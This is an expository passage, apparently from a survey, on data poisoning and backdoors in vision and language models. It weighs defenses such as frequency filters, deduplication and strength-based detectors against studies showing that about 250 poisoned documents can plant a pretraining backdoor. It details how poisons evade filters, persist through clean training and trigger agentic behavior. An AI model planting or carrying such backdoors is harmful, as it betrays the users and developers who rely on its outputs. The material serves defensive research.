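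Wang and colleagues connect the definition to the training data with a theorem about duplication frequency, the share of training examples that contain the element. Suppose *N* poisons contain the trigger and the model is one of *d* possible models. Let *R̂* be the model's average loss on the poisons, with the attacker's label as the right answer, and *R* its expected loss on new inputs with the trigger. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

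*R* < *R̂* + √[ (ln *d* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*N* ].

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of *N* random draws is likely to be from the true average. The ln *d* term appears because the limit must hold for all *d* models at once. As *N* grows, the square root shrinks (four times as many poisons halve it), so a model that fits the poisons is guaranteed to also respond to the trigger in new inputs.

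The theorem does not prove Wang and colleagues' conclusion that successful backdoors require duplicated elements, because an upper bound on the loss cannot show that an attack with few poisons will fail. The bound is also uninformative for real networks the size of BERT, the language model in most of their experiments. BERT has about 110 million weights. If each is a 32-bit number, ln *d* is about 2.4 billion, and the extra term stays above 1 until there are more than a billion poisons. A bound above 1 does not constrain a loss that lies between 0 and 1. The proof also does not require the examples to be malicious, so it would apply equally to *N* legitimate photographs of otterhounds.

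Their experiment is better evidence for the role of duplication. On a set of 6,920 sentences from film reviews, attacks with 1 to 25 poisoned sentences succeeded less than 50% of the time. The success rate was 89% with about 59 poisoned sentences (0.85% of the data) and 100% when 5% of the data was poisoned.

### Finding the element and testing it

The defense that Wang and colleagues built on this idea first trains a model on the suspect data as it is, then proceeds in two steps:

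1. It counts how many training examples contain each element and keeps those found in more than 0.5% of them. For the film reviews, this reduces 15,104 words to 368 candidates.
2. It adds each candidate to training examples that lack it and records how often the model gives any one particular label. Words and phrases go in at a random position, while for structures and styles another model rewrites the sentence. If the rate reaches 85%, the defense treats the element as a trigger and deletes every training example that contains it.

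It then trains a new model on what remains. The first step alone would be useless as a detector, because "the" and "is" are among the most duplicated words in English. It is there to save time, because the second step is slow.

Wang and colleagues tested the defense on three tasks: judging film reviews, detecting offensive posts and sorting news stories by topic. They used four kinds of trigger: the word "tq", the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", a particular sentence structure and a biblical style. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three tasks. The last column is for models trained after removing all the poisoned examples and nothing else.

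| Trigger | No defense | With the defense | Only the poisons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100% | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| Sentence | 100% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Structure | 95.0% | 16.5% | 14.3% |
| Style | 78.7% | 10.8% | 12.8% |

Even perfect removal does not bring the rate to zero, because a clean model also makes mistakes and rewriting a sentence can change its meaning. With the defense, average clean accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.89%.

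They also tried it on Alpaca 7B, a chat model from 2023, with the name "Joe Biden" as the trigger and negative answers about him as the planted behavior. The poisons made up 1% of the training data. The attack success rate fell from 44.5% to zero, while the average answer quality, rated by GPT-4 from 1 to 10, fell only from 5.0 to 4.9. But this defense deletes every example that contains the trigger, so it would also delete any legitimate examples about Biden.

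The 0.5% cutoff is less suitable for large datasets because it is based on the share of poisons, while the theorem depends on their number. In the film reviews, 0.5% is about 35 sentences, but in a collection of ten million examples it is 50,000. An attack that works with fewer than 50,000 poisons in the larger collection would never reach the second step.

### Does the element override everything else?

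The second step uses each candidate as the trigger and measures the attack success rate. This could help distinguish a trigger from a valid feature, because a trigger overrides the rest of the input, while a valid feature usually counts as evidence alongside it.

A simple classifier shows how a trigger differs from an ordinary word. Suppose each word in a review raises or lowers a score *s*, and the probability that the review is positive is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>). A harsh review has a score of −4, which gives a probability of 2%. Adding the word "superb", worth 2 points, raises the score to −2 and the probability to 12%, so the model still classifies the review as negative. Adding a trigger worth 9 points instead raises the score to 5 and the probability to 99%.

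Dirty-label poisons tend to produce such large values because they contain evidence against their labels. To fit "a dull, lifeless film tq" with the label "positive", the model has to let "tq" outweigh "dull" and "lifeless". Correctly labeled photographs of otterhounds contain no such conflict, so a model can fit them by combining the coat, the ears and the shape of the head. An override can also form without this conflict. When Wang and colleagues added "tq" only to sentences that were already positive, the attack success rate was still 96.4%, and their defense reduced it to 10.8%.

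The difference is one of degree, so the cutoff matters in principle. On the film reviews, moving it from 85% to 80% or 90% hardly changed the results, but this test used only one trigger.

The insertion test misses some backdoors because their triggers are not single elements. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks on language models that need several triggers to appear together, so adding any one of them has no effect. It also describes attacks triggered by the topic of a request, and adding a topic to a sentence changes its meaning. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), other attacks spread small strings across a conversation or use fine-tuning of the model as the trigger.

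Evidence also conflicts on how exact a trigger has to be. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in a prompt hardly mattered, which suits a test that inserts words at random. But words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, so those models had learned something broader than that one trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and related phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not set off the backdoor.

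### An attack on one chosen input

Some attackers want the model to misclassify a single test image that they chose in advance. They use no trigger and leave that image unaltered. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that alter correctly labeled training images too slightly for a person to notice. Their main method adjusts the pixels so that training on these images pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the chosen image with the wrong label would.

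Xu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data to make models misclassify airplane images from the CIFAR-10 test set. They targeted 100 images and tried to have each one classified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for about 59% of the image-class pairs, and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

The override criterion does not detect this attack, because the attack has no element that can be added to other inputs. The group effect on the chosen image would be large if leaving all the poisons out of training restored the right answer, but to measure it, a defender would have to suspect both the image and the poisons.

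The attack also tends to work best on images that are hard to classify. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly over the course of training. Attacks succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 airplane images classified correctly least often, and 47% of the time on the 50 classified correctly most often. Some of this gap may be trivial, because a clean model already gave the class the attacker wanted in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations they examined across all classes. The relationship was not consistent on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each.

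### A poisoned subpopulation without a trigger

An attacker can also target a whole natural subpopulation, such as otterhounds, by adding otterhound photographs labeled "beagle" to the training data. Anyone who later submits an ordinary otterhound photograph may get the wrong breed. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced this attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* as a midpoint between attacks on one input and attacks that reduce accuracy on all inputs.

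They used a neural network to sort the data into 100 clusters of inputs that the network represents similarly, then added poisons, which were copies of one cluster's members with a wrong label. They measured the damage as the accuracy lost on new members of that cluster. On CIFAR-10, with as many poisons as original members, the five most affected clusters lost an average of 62 percentage points. On a task of classifying faces by gender, with 7,000 training images, an average of 38 poisons lowered accuracy on the five most affected clusters by 39 points. Accuracy on inputs outside the target cluster fell by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 3 on the faces.

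With these poisons, the model may use an otterhound's whole appearance to arrive at "beagle", just as it would to arrive at the right answer. No single feature overrides the others, and there is no patch or word to transfer to other inputs. Leaving out the whole group of poisons has a large effect, as leaving out all the examples of any rare breed does. The attack therefore looks like ordinary learning about a subpopulation, both in how the model uses features and in the effect of the group, except that the labels are wrong.

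The attack exploits coupling, the property that makes memorization useful in Feldman's theory. If fitting one example of a subpopulation improves predictions on others of its kind, fitting a wrong label makes those predictions worse. Using a simplified version of Feldman's model, Jagielski and colleagues studied learners that assign one of two labels to each subpopulation as a whole. They proved that for *n* training examples from *k* subpopulations, some attack with at most *n*/*k* poisoned examples gives the learner less than an even chance of returning the classifier it would have returned without them. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 subpopulations, that is 50 poisoned examples. The smallest subpopulation has at most *n*/*k* clean examples, so the attacker can add an equal number with the opposite label, leaving the learner no majority to follow.

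Real networks behave differently from this model. In the experiments, no subpopulation fell to zero accuracy, even with twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones. The theorem also covers only automatic defenses. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that people could detect an attack with a varied and carefully labeled validation set, if they knew which subpopulations to check.

Automatic defenses can even increase the damage from poisoning. One such defense repeatedly removes the training examples with the highest loss. In a small artificial dataset, 30 poisoned examples outnumbered the 20 honest ones from the same subpopulation. The model learned the poisoned label, so the honest examples had the higher loss and the defense removed them. On the face data, the defense eliminated nearly all the damage in some clusters, but in one cluster the damage rose from 24 to 26 points.

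The attack depends on whether the network treats the target as a group. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) flipped the labels of online comments about particular topics, such as religions, until wrong labels outnumbered right ones two to one. The accuracy of all four language models fell by more than 80 points on average in groups with more than 5,000 comments, but by only 1 to 13 points, depending on the model, in groups with fewer than 200. In a group of 314 nontoxic comments labeled as being about Buddhists, accuracy fell by 2 points for the smallest model and by 82 for one of the larger ones.

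People had defined these groups by subject, and a small model may not represent "comments about Buddhists" as a group. If so, coupling is weak, and the wrong labels don't spread to new comments. Weak coupling should also limit how much a few correct examples can help. Jagielski and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In the face data, clusters drawn from a network's own representation were easier to poison than groups defined by age and race. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also found large differences between subpopulations in a census dataset, even with stronger attacks.

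### A word that rightly decides the label

The override criterion can also flag legitimate features. In the data on offensive posts, Wang and colleagues planted only the word "tq", but their defense also identified three vulgar insults as triggers. These words were common in the data and strongly associated with the label "offensive", so adding one to a harmless post usually changed the model's answer. Over ten runs, the defense found the planted word every time, but only 26% of the elements it flagged on this task were planted triggers. In the other eleven combinations of task and attack, it raised no false alarms.

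Wang and colleagues regard the insults as "natural backdoors" caused by bias in the dataset. They may be partly right, since a post can quote an insult without being offensive. But adding a vulgar insult to a harmless post often makes the post offensive, and then the model is right to change its answer. β-memorization does not distinguish between the two cases.

Clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.2% after the defense deleted every post that contained a flagged word, compared with 94.1% when only the poisoned posts were removed. A truly rare word would have escaped deletion only because the defense didn't test words that appeared in less than 0.5% of the posts.

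A better criterion would count an element as a trigger only if adding it changes the model's answer but not the correct answer. The word "tq" meets this condition in a film review, since a negative review is still negative after the word is added. An insult added to a polite post usually does not, because it changes the correct answer too. But applying the criterion requires someone who knows the correct answer for the altered text. The training labels cannot be used for this, because negative reviews that contain "tq" are labeled "positive" in the poisoned data.

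## How many examples a trigger or a rare fact needs in a language model

The attack on film reviews succeeded with about 59 poisoned sentences, or 0.85% of the data. A language model's pretraining data can contain hundreds of billions of tokens, and 0.85% of that is more text than most attackers could plant. Large datasets protect models if a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of examples. In the second case, adding data also makes the poisoned examples a smaller part of what a filter has to search.

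### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for minimizing loss with a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times.

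The planted behavior was to write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short made-up tag) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team then had the trained models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as tokens picked at random from 50 equally likely options. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably broken.

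| Weights | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

At every model size, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

"Near-constant" is a loose description because the experiment used only three numbers of poisons. The attack needed between 100 and 250 poisons for each model, so the number could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without showing up in the results. But the experiment clearly rules out a fixed share of the training data, which would have meant more than 20 times as many poisons for the largest model as for the smallest.

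Model size and data also grew together in the main comparison. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have made up for the extra data diluting the poisoned documents. However, 250 poisoned documents still worked when model size was fixed and the data was halved or doubled, which is evidence against this explanation.

### Ratio, order and later training

To test more settings with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from saved intermediate versions. This time the poisoned examples taught the model to switch from English to German after a phrase of three Latin-sounding words. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate depended almost entirely on how many of these examples the model had seen. The amount of earlier clean training made little difference. Versions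 saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches all learned the switch from four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples.

Those four batches contained about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch is inefficient, and the team suspects that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps with poisoned examples, however many each step contains. The near-constant number therefore applies when poisoned examples are spread thinly through the data, as they would be if an attacker planted documents on the web.

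In fine-tuning, the amount of clean data mattered just as little. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from 2024, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how well a given number of poisons worked. A formula they fitted to these runs implies that the number needed for 80% success rises only from about 30 to 34, although they warn that other formulas would fit too. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 50 to 90 poisons were enough to trigger the switch to German with 80% success in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. But raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) 16-fold reduced the number needed from 90 to 20.

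Fine-tuning attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When they all came first, later clean training weakened the backdoor and had almost removed it after 100,000 examples. In Pythia, clean pretraining weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that varied with how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples. Training directly against the behavior worked much faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack's success rate to below 30%.

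Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more complex one in an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. The behavior had to survive several stages of clean training before it could appear. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it appeared on 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as many documents, it appeared on 20%. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that the figure of 250 documents does not apply to all backdoors.

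### How often a fact has to appear

The classic evidence for legitimate facts comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

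People with the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model had rarely answered them correctly.

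Such counts are rough. When the team checked 300 of the documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so 250 documents may amount to about 80 statements of the fact. Searching for an exact sentence, by contrast, understates how often a model has seen the content, because a copy with one different punctuation mark does not count as a match (*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, 2026).

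Invented facts avoid the problem because researchers know exactly how often they inserted them. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, put biographies of 20,000 imaginary people into a billion tokens of web text. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times, with the sentences reordered and reworded. Models with about 40 million weights rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. In a similar experiment with models of 360 million weights, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and leveled off near 1,000.

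Whether a model learns a fact depends on more than the number of exposures. According to *LMEnt* (2025), it may also depend on when the fact first appears in training and how the text refers to its subject. The fact's share of the data can also be decisive. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million weights had learned almost none of them after about 3,000 exposures to each. The model learned them quickly when their share was above a threshold.

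Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model cannot store everything, and it lowers its loss most by storing what occurs most often, so facts below a certain frequency are not stored. Removing some facts from the training data can therefore help. When the team deleted half of 1.28 million biographies, the accuracy of a model with 410 million weights rose from near zero to 37%, because each remaining biography appeared twice as often.

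Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, also found that dilution weakens memorization. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. For the same model size and number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the insertions less well than models trained on 100 billion.

### Number or share

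It is tempting to conclude that backdoors depend on the number of examples and facts on their share of the data. But the two sets of results are closer than they look. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, the threshold frequency fell roughly in proportion to *M*<sup>−1.15</sup>, where *M* is the number of weights. The number of exposures at the threshold is this frequency times the size of the training set. If the training set grows in proportion to *M*, as it did in the main backdoor experiment, then

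exposures needed ∝ *M*<sup>−1.15</sup> × *M* = *M*<sup>−0.15</sup>.

A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, would need about 30% fewer exposures to a fact. This estimate extrapolates from small models and invented biographies, but it suggests that a rare fact, like a backdoor, might need a nearly constant number of documents when models and data grow together. The constant number in the backdoor experiment therefore can't be used to tell a backdoor from a rare fact.

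The better evidence for a difference between backdoors and memorization comes from comparisons at a fixed model size. A hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data barely affected the backdoor, whereas a fivefold increase in pretraining data weakened memorization in the models of Wei and colleagues. The comparison is limited because the two results come from different stages of training. The only backdoor test in full pretraining at a fixed model size covered a fourfold range of data and just three poison counts.

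### Why equal counts can mean different things

A poisoned document can provide much more training signal than a document that mentions a fact, so their counts aren't directly comparable. The 250 gibberish documents contained about 160,000 random tokens after the trigger. Random tokens are nearly impossible to predict, so each one caused a large update to the weights. A statement of someone's birthplace may have only two or three tokens that carry the fact, so 250 statements supply fewer than a thousand such tokens.

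The model also has much less to learn from the poisoned examples, because they all support one rule and any gibberish counts as success. A fact requires one particular answer, and in the biography experiments hundreds of thousands of such answers had to share one model's capacity.

The number of examples a fact needs also depends on how the question is worded. A tester sets off a backdoor with the exact string from training, but people can ask about a fact in many ways. When a prompt contained most of a person's biography, Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model supplied the missing details with nearly 100% accuracy after only 16 copies. Its accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. Training on paraphrases instead of exact copies improved this model's accuracy on name-only prompts when the number of repetitions was high.

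A model can need anywhere from 16 to several hundred exposures to learn a fact, depending on how one tests for it, and from 50 to many thousands of examples to learn a backdoor, depending on what the backdoor does. Both ranges include 250, but this overlap is not evidence that a model learns facts and backdoors in the same way. A fair comparison would use one trigger and one fact, each with a fixed prompt, and outputs that are equally long and equally surprising.

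### What frequency and duplication filters would catch

Developers already remove repeated text from pretraining data. The pipeline for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, deletes exact copies of documents, near-duplicates and long repeated passages. It finds near-duplicates with MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. For scientific papers, it looks for pairs that are at least 75% similar.

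Document-level deduplication would stop an attacker who posted one document 250 times, but not the gibberish attack, in which the documents shared only a short trigger and had different openings and random tokens. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages and ran the pages through a current filtering pipeline. Adding document-level deduplication did not affect how much of the planted text survived.

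A stricter rule against duplicates would mostly delete legitimate text. In the training mix of *K2-V2* (2025), another open model, web documents with 101 to 1,000 duplicates make up about 0.3% of the data. That is roughly 2,000 times the share of the 250 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-weight model's data. K2-V2's developers keep one copy of each such document and repeat it eight times in training, because they treat frequent copying as an indirect sign of quality.

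Other developers also use duplicate counts instead of removing every extra copy. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) warns that heavy deduplication can discard useful information about how often documents naturally occur. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared keeping one copy of each repeated passage with keeping a number that depends on the passage's frequency and length. The second method had a slightly higher average score on eight benchmarks, 52.9 against 52.1. But *FineWeb2* (2025) found that extremely common documents are generally of lower quality, and *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) limits their weight because they are often spam or boilerplate.

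A filter could instead count individual strings, such as names and phrases, as the defense based on memorized elements does. To catch the gibberish attack, it would have to flag strings found in as few as 250 documents. The quiz facts that Kandpal and colleagues studied mostly had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, and a little-known beetle or a village mayor may have fewer. The Latin-sounding trigger also looks like the scientific name of a species. Deleting every document that contains such a string would remove legitimate rare facts as well as the backdoor.

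A gentler measure, limiting each rare string to 100 documents, might have prevented the gibberish backdoor, which failed with 100 poisoned documents, while leaving enough text to learn many of the facts in Lu and Zhang's experiment. But some facts need several hundred exposures, and some fine-tuning attacks need fewer than 100 poisoned examples. The limit also fails if the trigger is ordinary text, as Hu and colleagues showed it can be, because legitimate uses then add to the count.

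The text after a string is more informative than how often the string occurs. Every poisoned document has gibberish after the trigger, unlike the sensible and varied sentences that follow the name of a beetle. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the documents, this removed gibberish-type poisons but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as that one car brand is better than another. Those claims have no trigger, so they are not backdoors in the strict sense, but they are the hardest case for a filter. A false claim in 250 differently worded documents appears as often as a little-known fact and reads just like one. To separate them, a filter would need information about whether the claim is true or who wrote the documents.

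## Whether the two can be told apart in principle

A filter that depends on who wrote a document, or on whether its claims are true, needs information from outside the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defense against backdoors has this problem in some form. Nothing in a training set marks a trigger as a trigger, so a defense can find one only by relying on assumptions about natural data or about the attack.

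### The argument step by step

Their argument has four steps:

1. A trigger is a feature of the data. A feature here means any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "shows cat ears" or "has a white square in the corner". The training examples with that property are the feature's support.
2. Nobody has an exact description of natural images, so without further assumptions any feature might be natural.
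3. Some natural features that a model needs for good accuracy have as little support as an attack does. Here Khaddaj and colleagues rely on Feldman's work on the long tail.
4. Therefore no rule that is free of assumptions removes triggers and nothing else.

The second step differs from classical statistics, which also studies data that an adversary has partly corrupted. Statisticians usually assume that the honest data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve, which lets them treat a point far from the center as suspicious, but photographs don't follow such a distribution.

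Two collections of beetle photographs could be identical in every pixel but differ in how they were made. In each, 60 photographs labeled as one rare species show a beetle with a small white mark on its wing case. In the first collection, the mark is real, and experts use it to recognize the species. In the second, an attacker drew the mark on photographs of other beetles. A rule that uses only the training set must treat both collections the same way, so it either keeps the poisoned photographs in the second or deletes rare valid examples from the first.

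This shows that no rule can be right in every conceivable world. A rule may still work well in the actual one, where some patterns, such as the repeated white square, are unlikely to arise by chance. The practical question is which assumptions are safe, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by the ones they make:

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisons form a separate group in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defense can make them blend in |
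| The trigger has a particular size or shape | The attacker can use some other inconspicuous trigger |
| Poisons do not improve accuracy on clean examples | Some clean-label poisons do |
| Features with large support are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features have small support |

The last assumption matters most for rare valid examples. It underlies a defense by Levine and Feizi, which guarantees that an attacker who changes up to a fixed number of training examples cannot change the prediction. A model with this guarantee can rely little on features that only a few examples support. Khaddaj and colleagues note that the defense keeps competitive accuracy only when it guards against a limited number of poisoned examples.

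### Natural features that act as triggers

To show that a trigger can look natural, Khaddaj and colleagues added computer-generated hats to some of the cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. Models trained on these images were more likely to predict "cat" for a picture of something else if it had a hat added. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it.

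Their second example needs no change to the training set. When they pasted a small tennis ball into a photograph of a fish, an ordinary ImageNet classifier changed its prediction from "fish" to "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, in which adding antlers to images of other classes made a model more likely to predict "deer".

The antlers are the more convincing of these two natural triggers, because a frog with antlers is still a frog and the model's new answer is wrong. The new answer for the photograph of a fish and a tennis ball is defensible, since the photograph does contain a tennis ball, which is one of ImageNet's classes.

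In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded models, all trained by other people in the ordinary way, for the kinds of trigger that attackers plant. They define a natural backdoor as a fixed change to inputs that makes a model misclassify most of them, though a person would still put them in their original class. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

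One of these triggers, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, made a standard ImageNet network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification for 90% of the test reviews.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, which supports the view of triggers as features. But they found the triggers by searching trained models, and a patch found this way need not resemble anything a person would notice in the training images. They also retrained models to resist these triggers, which reduced accuracy by less than 2%. Most of the natural backdoors were therefore probably not essential to accuracy, although average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare cases.

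Natural and planted features can also reinforce each other. In one experiment in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and some ordinary images in the target class already showed similar eyeglasses. Once the attacker had added a few images with sunglasses, those ordinary images strengthened the backdoor. A defender who deletes everything that supports such a trigger will also delete some legitimate examples.

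### A case with a proof

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples and an informal argument. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove a related result about a game without poisoned training data. An attacker alters a function so that its answer changes on one input, the trigger, but stays the same almost everywhere else. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which pair it is.

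Suppose every function in the game answers 0 on all inputs except one, where it answers 1. If the attacker may choose both functions after learning the trigger, it can win by picking an original whose exception is the trigger and an altered function whose exception is some other random input. The backdoor is then the absence of a legitimate exception. Whether the function is the original or the altered one, the defender sees one exception in a random place and an input on which the function almost certainly answers 0. The defender cannot distinguish the two cases and can only guess.

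Christiano and colleagues remove this symmetry by drawing the trigger at random after the original function is fixed. A defender can then use the function's answers on random inputs to predict the correct answer on the suspect input. If the actual answer differs, the input is probably a trigger.

The defender's chance of success depends on the VC dimension of the set of possible functions, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing power, this chance approaches 1 exactly when the two functions differ on a share of inputs much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. More flexible sets of functions are therefore harder to defend. The analysis also assumes a random trigger, but a real attacker need not choose the trigger at random.

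### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, they first define an output function *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*k*) for each feature φ. It is the average output on an example with the feature, for models whose training data included exactly *k* other examples with it and not the example itself. The strength at *k* is the gain from one more:

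*s*<sub>φ</sub>(*k*) = *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*k* + 1) − *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*k*)

The output here is the margin, which is the raw score of the example's label minus the highest raw score of any other class. If the average margin on images with a white square is 2.0 after training on 40 such images and 2.3 after training on 41, the strength at 40 is the difference, 0.3.

To see how a real trigger behaves, they ran the standard patch attack on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with a small red square as the trigger. They then trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the data. The number of poisoned images in each half varied by chance, so they grouped the networks by that number and averaged the margins. Networks trained on more poisoned images had higher margins on poisoned images they had not seen, while margins on clean images stayed the same.

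The formal assumption compares the trigger only with features that appear in the same number of training examples. If there are *p* poisons and each network trains on a fraction α of the data, the trigger must be stronger at α*p* examples than any other feature that appears in *p* examples of the full dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by what an attack must achieve. Models trained without poisons do not give triggered images the attacker's label, and models trained with all *p* poisons do, so the output must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and *p*.

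Their detector turns the assumption into a procedure:

1. For each training example, fit a linear formula that predicts the margin on it from which other examples were in the training data. The formula gives every other example a weight for its effect on this one.
2. Search for groups of examples that raise one another's margins much more than outside examples do. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this difference in average weights approximates the strength of the feature that the group shares.
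3. Score each example by how often it ends up in such a group.
4. Delete the highest-scoring 10% of the training set and train a new model.

If the trigger is sufficiently stronger than competing features and the linear formulas are accurate enough, the poisoned examples are provably the best group of their size. Finding the best group exactly takes too long, so the search starts from a random group and swaps members as long as the result improves. The search runs 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120.

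The table gives results for four of the eight attacks they tried. For the dirty-label attack with 5% poisons, they deleted 20% of the data instead of 10%.

| Attack | Accuracy on triggered images, no defense | With the detector | Clean accuracy, no defense | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% poisons | 19.9% | 85.1% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Clean-label, 1.5% poisons | 75.6% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 83.8% |
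| Dirty-label, 5% poisons | 12.9% | 83.1% | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| Clean-label, 5% poisons | 41.9% | 84.8% | 87.1% | 84.9% |

In all eight cases, the new model was about as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones. None of the four older defenses compared achieved this for every attack. The best of them matched the detector on the dirty-label attacks and lost less clean accuracy, but one clean-label attack reduced its accuracy on triggered images to 71%.

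Using the detector lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. At a 1.5% poisoning rate, 750 images are poisoned and the detector deletes 5,000, so at least 4,250 of the deleted images are clean. Average accuracy cannot show whether many of these clean images were rare valid examples.

### When a rare valid feature is stronger

Khaddaj and colleagues use a rare dog breed to illustrate a strong feature. Accuracy on the breed rises quickly with each added photograph of it, while one more photograph with grass in the background makes little difference. This is a problem for the detector because rare breeds are strong features for the same reason triggers are.

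Adding up the strengths at every count gives the total rise in output:

*s*<sub>φ</sub>(0) + *s*<sub>φ</sub>(1) + … + *s*<sub>φ</sub>(*p* − 1) = *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*p*) − *g*<sub>φ</sub>(0)

The right-hand side is essentially the group effect, the change in output when all examples with the feature are left out. In the earlier invented example, the group effect was 0.98 for 100 poisons with a white square and 0.87 for 100 otterhounds. The average strengths are therefore nearly the same, at 0.0098 per poison and 0.0087 per otterhound.

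Which feature is stronger at a given number of examples depends on how quickly the model learns each. Suppose the model learns the square completely from 30 poisons, while its accuracy on otterhounds is still improving at 100 examples. A detector that trains on half the data sees about 50 examples of each. At that point another otterhound still helps but another poison doesn't, so the otterhounds are the stronger feature.

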